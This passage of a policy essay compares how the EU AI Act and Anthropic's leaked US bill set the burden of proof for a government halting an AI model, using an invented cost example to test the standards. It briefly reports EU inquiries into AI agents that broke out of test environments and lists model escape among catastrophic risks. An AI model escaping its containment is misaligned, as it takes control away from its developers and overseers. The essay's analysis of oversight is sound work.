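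In the European Union, the Commission can act without first persuading a court. Its AI Office has held enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. Under Article 93 of the *EU AI Act*, the Commission may request safety measures if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk at EU level. It may also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The bar for starting an inquiry is lower. Article 90 lets a panel of scientists send the AI Office a reasoned alert if it has "reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk, and the Commission may then investigate.

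Neither phrase specifies a probability. A regulator with a well-documented estimate of 2% could plausibly claim a substantiated concern, even if it thought the developer's 0.1% was more likely to be right. The developer can offer commitments during a "structured dialogue" or challenge a decision in court afterward, but by then it has to ask for a change.

The Commission has been slow to use these powers. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the AI agents that had broken out of test environments, and in early December it was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), and fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. However, the law exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during internal testing.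 If it doesn't, the low burden of proof won't help the Commission.

A bill that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress would put the burden on the government. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent. It would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

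The invented catastrophe is 500 times larger than the damage threshold, but its size would not make up for a low probability. A judge who took "imminent" to mean "likely to happen soon" would reject a case based on a 2% annual probability, since the regulator would be giving a 98% chance that the catastrophe does not happen that year. Comparing costs avoids this problem because it multiplies probability by harm instead of testing each separately.

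The procedure would add to the burden. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court with its own detailed case, separate from anything an independent evaluator had said, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would have to consider how blocking the AI model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that nothing requires the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking it. In the invented example, the court would have to consider the $2 billion harm from blocking the model, but would not have to consider the $10 billion harm from leaving it available.

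The government would also know less than the company it was trying to stop. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves. According to Stanciuc, the developer could pay them a fee that did not vary with their findings, and they would have 72 hours to warn the Commerce Department of an imminent risk. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that an evaluator the developer had picked would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

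Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the standard for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does. He compared it to urgent workplace safety cases, where the government also goes to court. Mowshowitz answered that a court can stop a dangerous workplace quickly, without first notifying the employer, and that AI mistakes may be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to take a model down before arguing the case.

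Something like that happened in June 2026, when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic blocked both models for all users, and the Cato Institute complained that the government had given no public explanation. LawAI, a legal research group, described the decision as a de facto licensing regime and wrote that whether it was wise depends on whom you believe about how serious a vulnerability was. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether this was a false alarm. A rule like this could be abused, so Cimino's concern is reasonable.

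It is unclear whether the draft would have prevented such a decision. Stanciuc reports that the draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, while Cimino says it would leave export controls and other national security powers in place.

Anthropic's position on the burden of proof has shifted. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have the power to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", which does not require the harm to be imminent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this framework with OpenAI's, under which an evaluator could not block a release. After the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the parts of the draft that override state laws. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined new legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier,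 Part 2* (2026). He would let the government block releases, and even internal training, that present an "unacceptable risk to the public", through a well-defined administrative process that avoids arbitrary or secret judgments.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments, given the current state of risk assessment. That doubt seems right, because a rule such as "delay if the average of the two figures is above 0.4%" would still depend on a factor that nobody can test. A fixed rule can at least make the judgments visible by requiring each side to attach them to particular numbers.

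The regulator's burden of proof could also rise with the length of the hold. A regulator might need only a reasoned suspicion to hold a release for two weeks, which would cost about $77 million in the invented example. It would need a substantiated case to extend the hold for a few months, and a court's approval to go beyond that. During the first hold, testers could measure the share of attackers who get past the safeguards. If the developer refused to cooperate, the regulator could use its own value for that share, as the NRC does when a nuclear operator withholds information.
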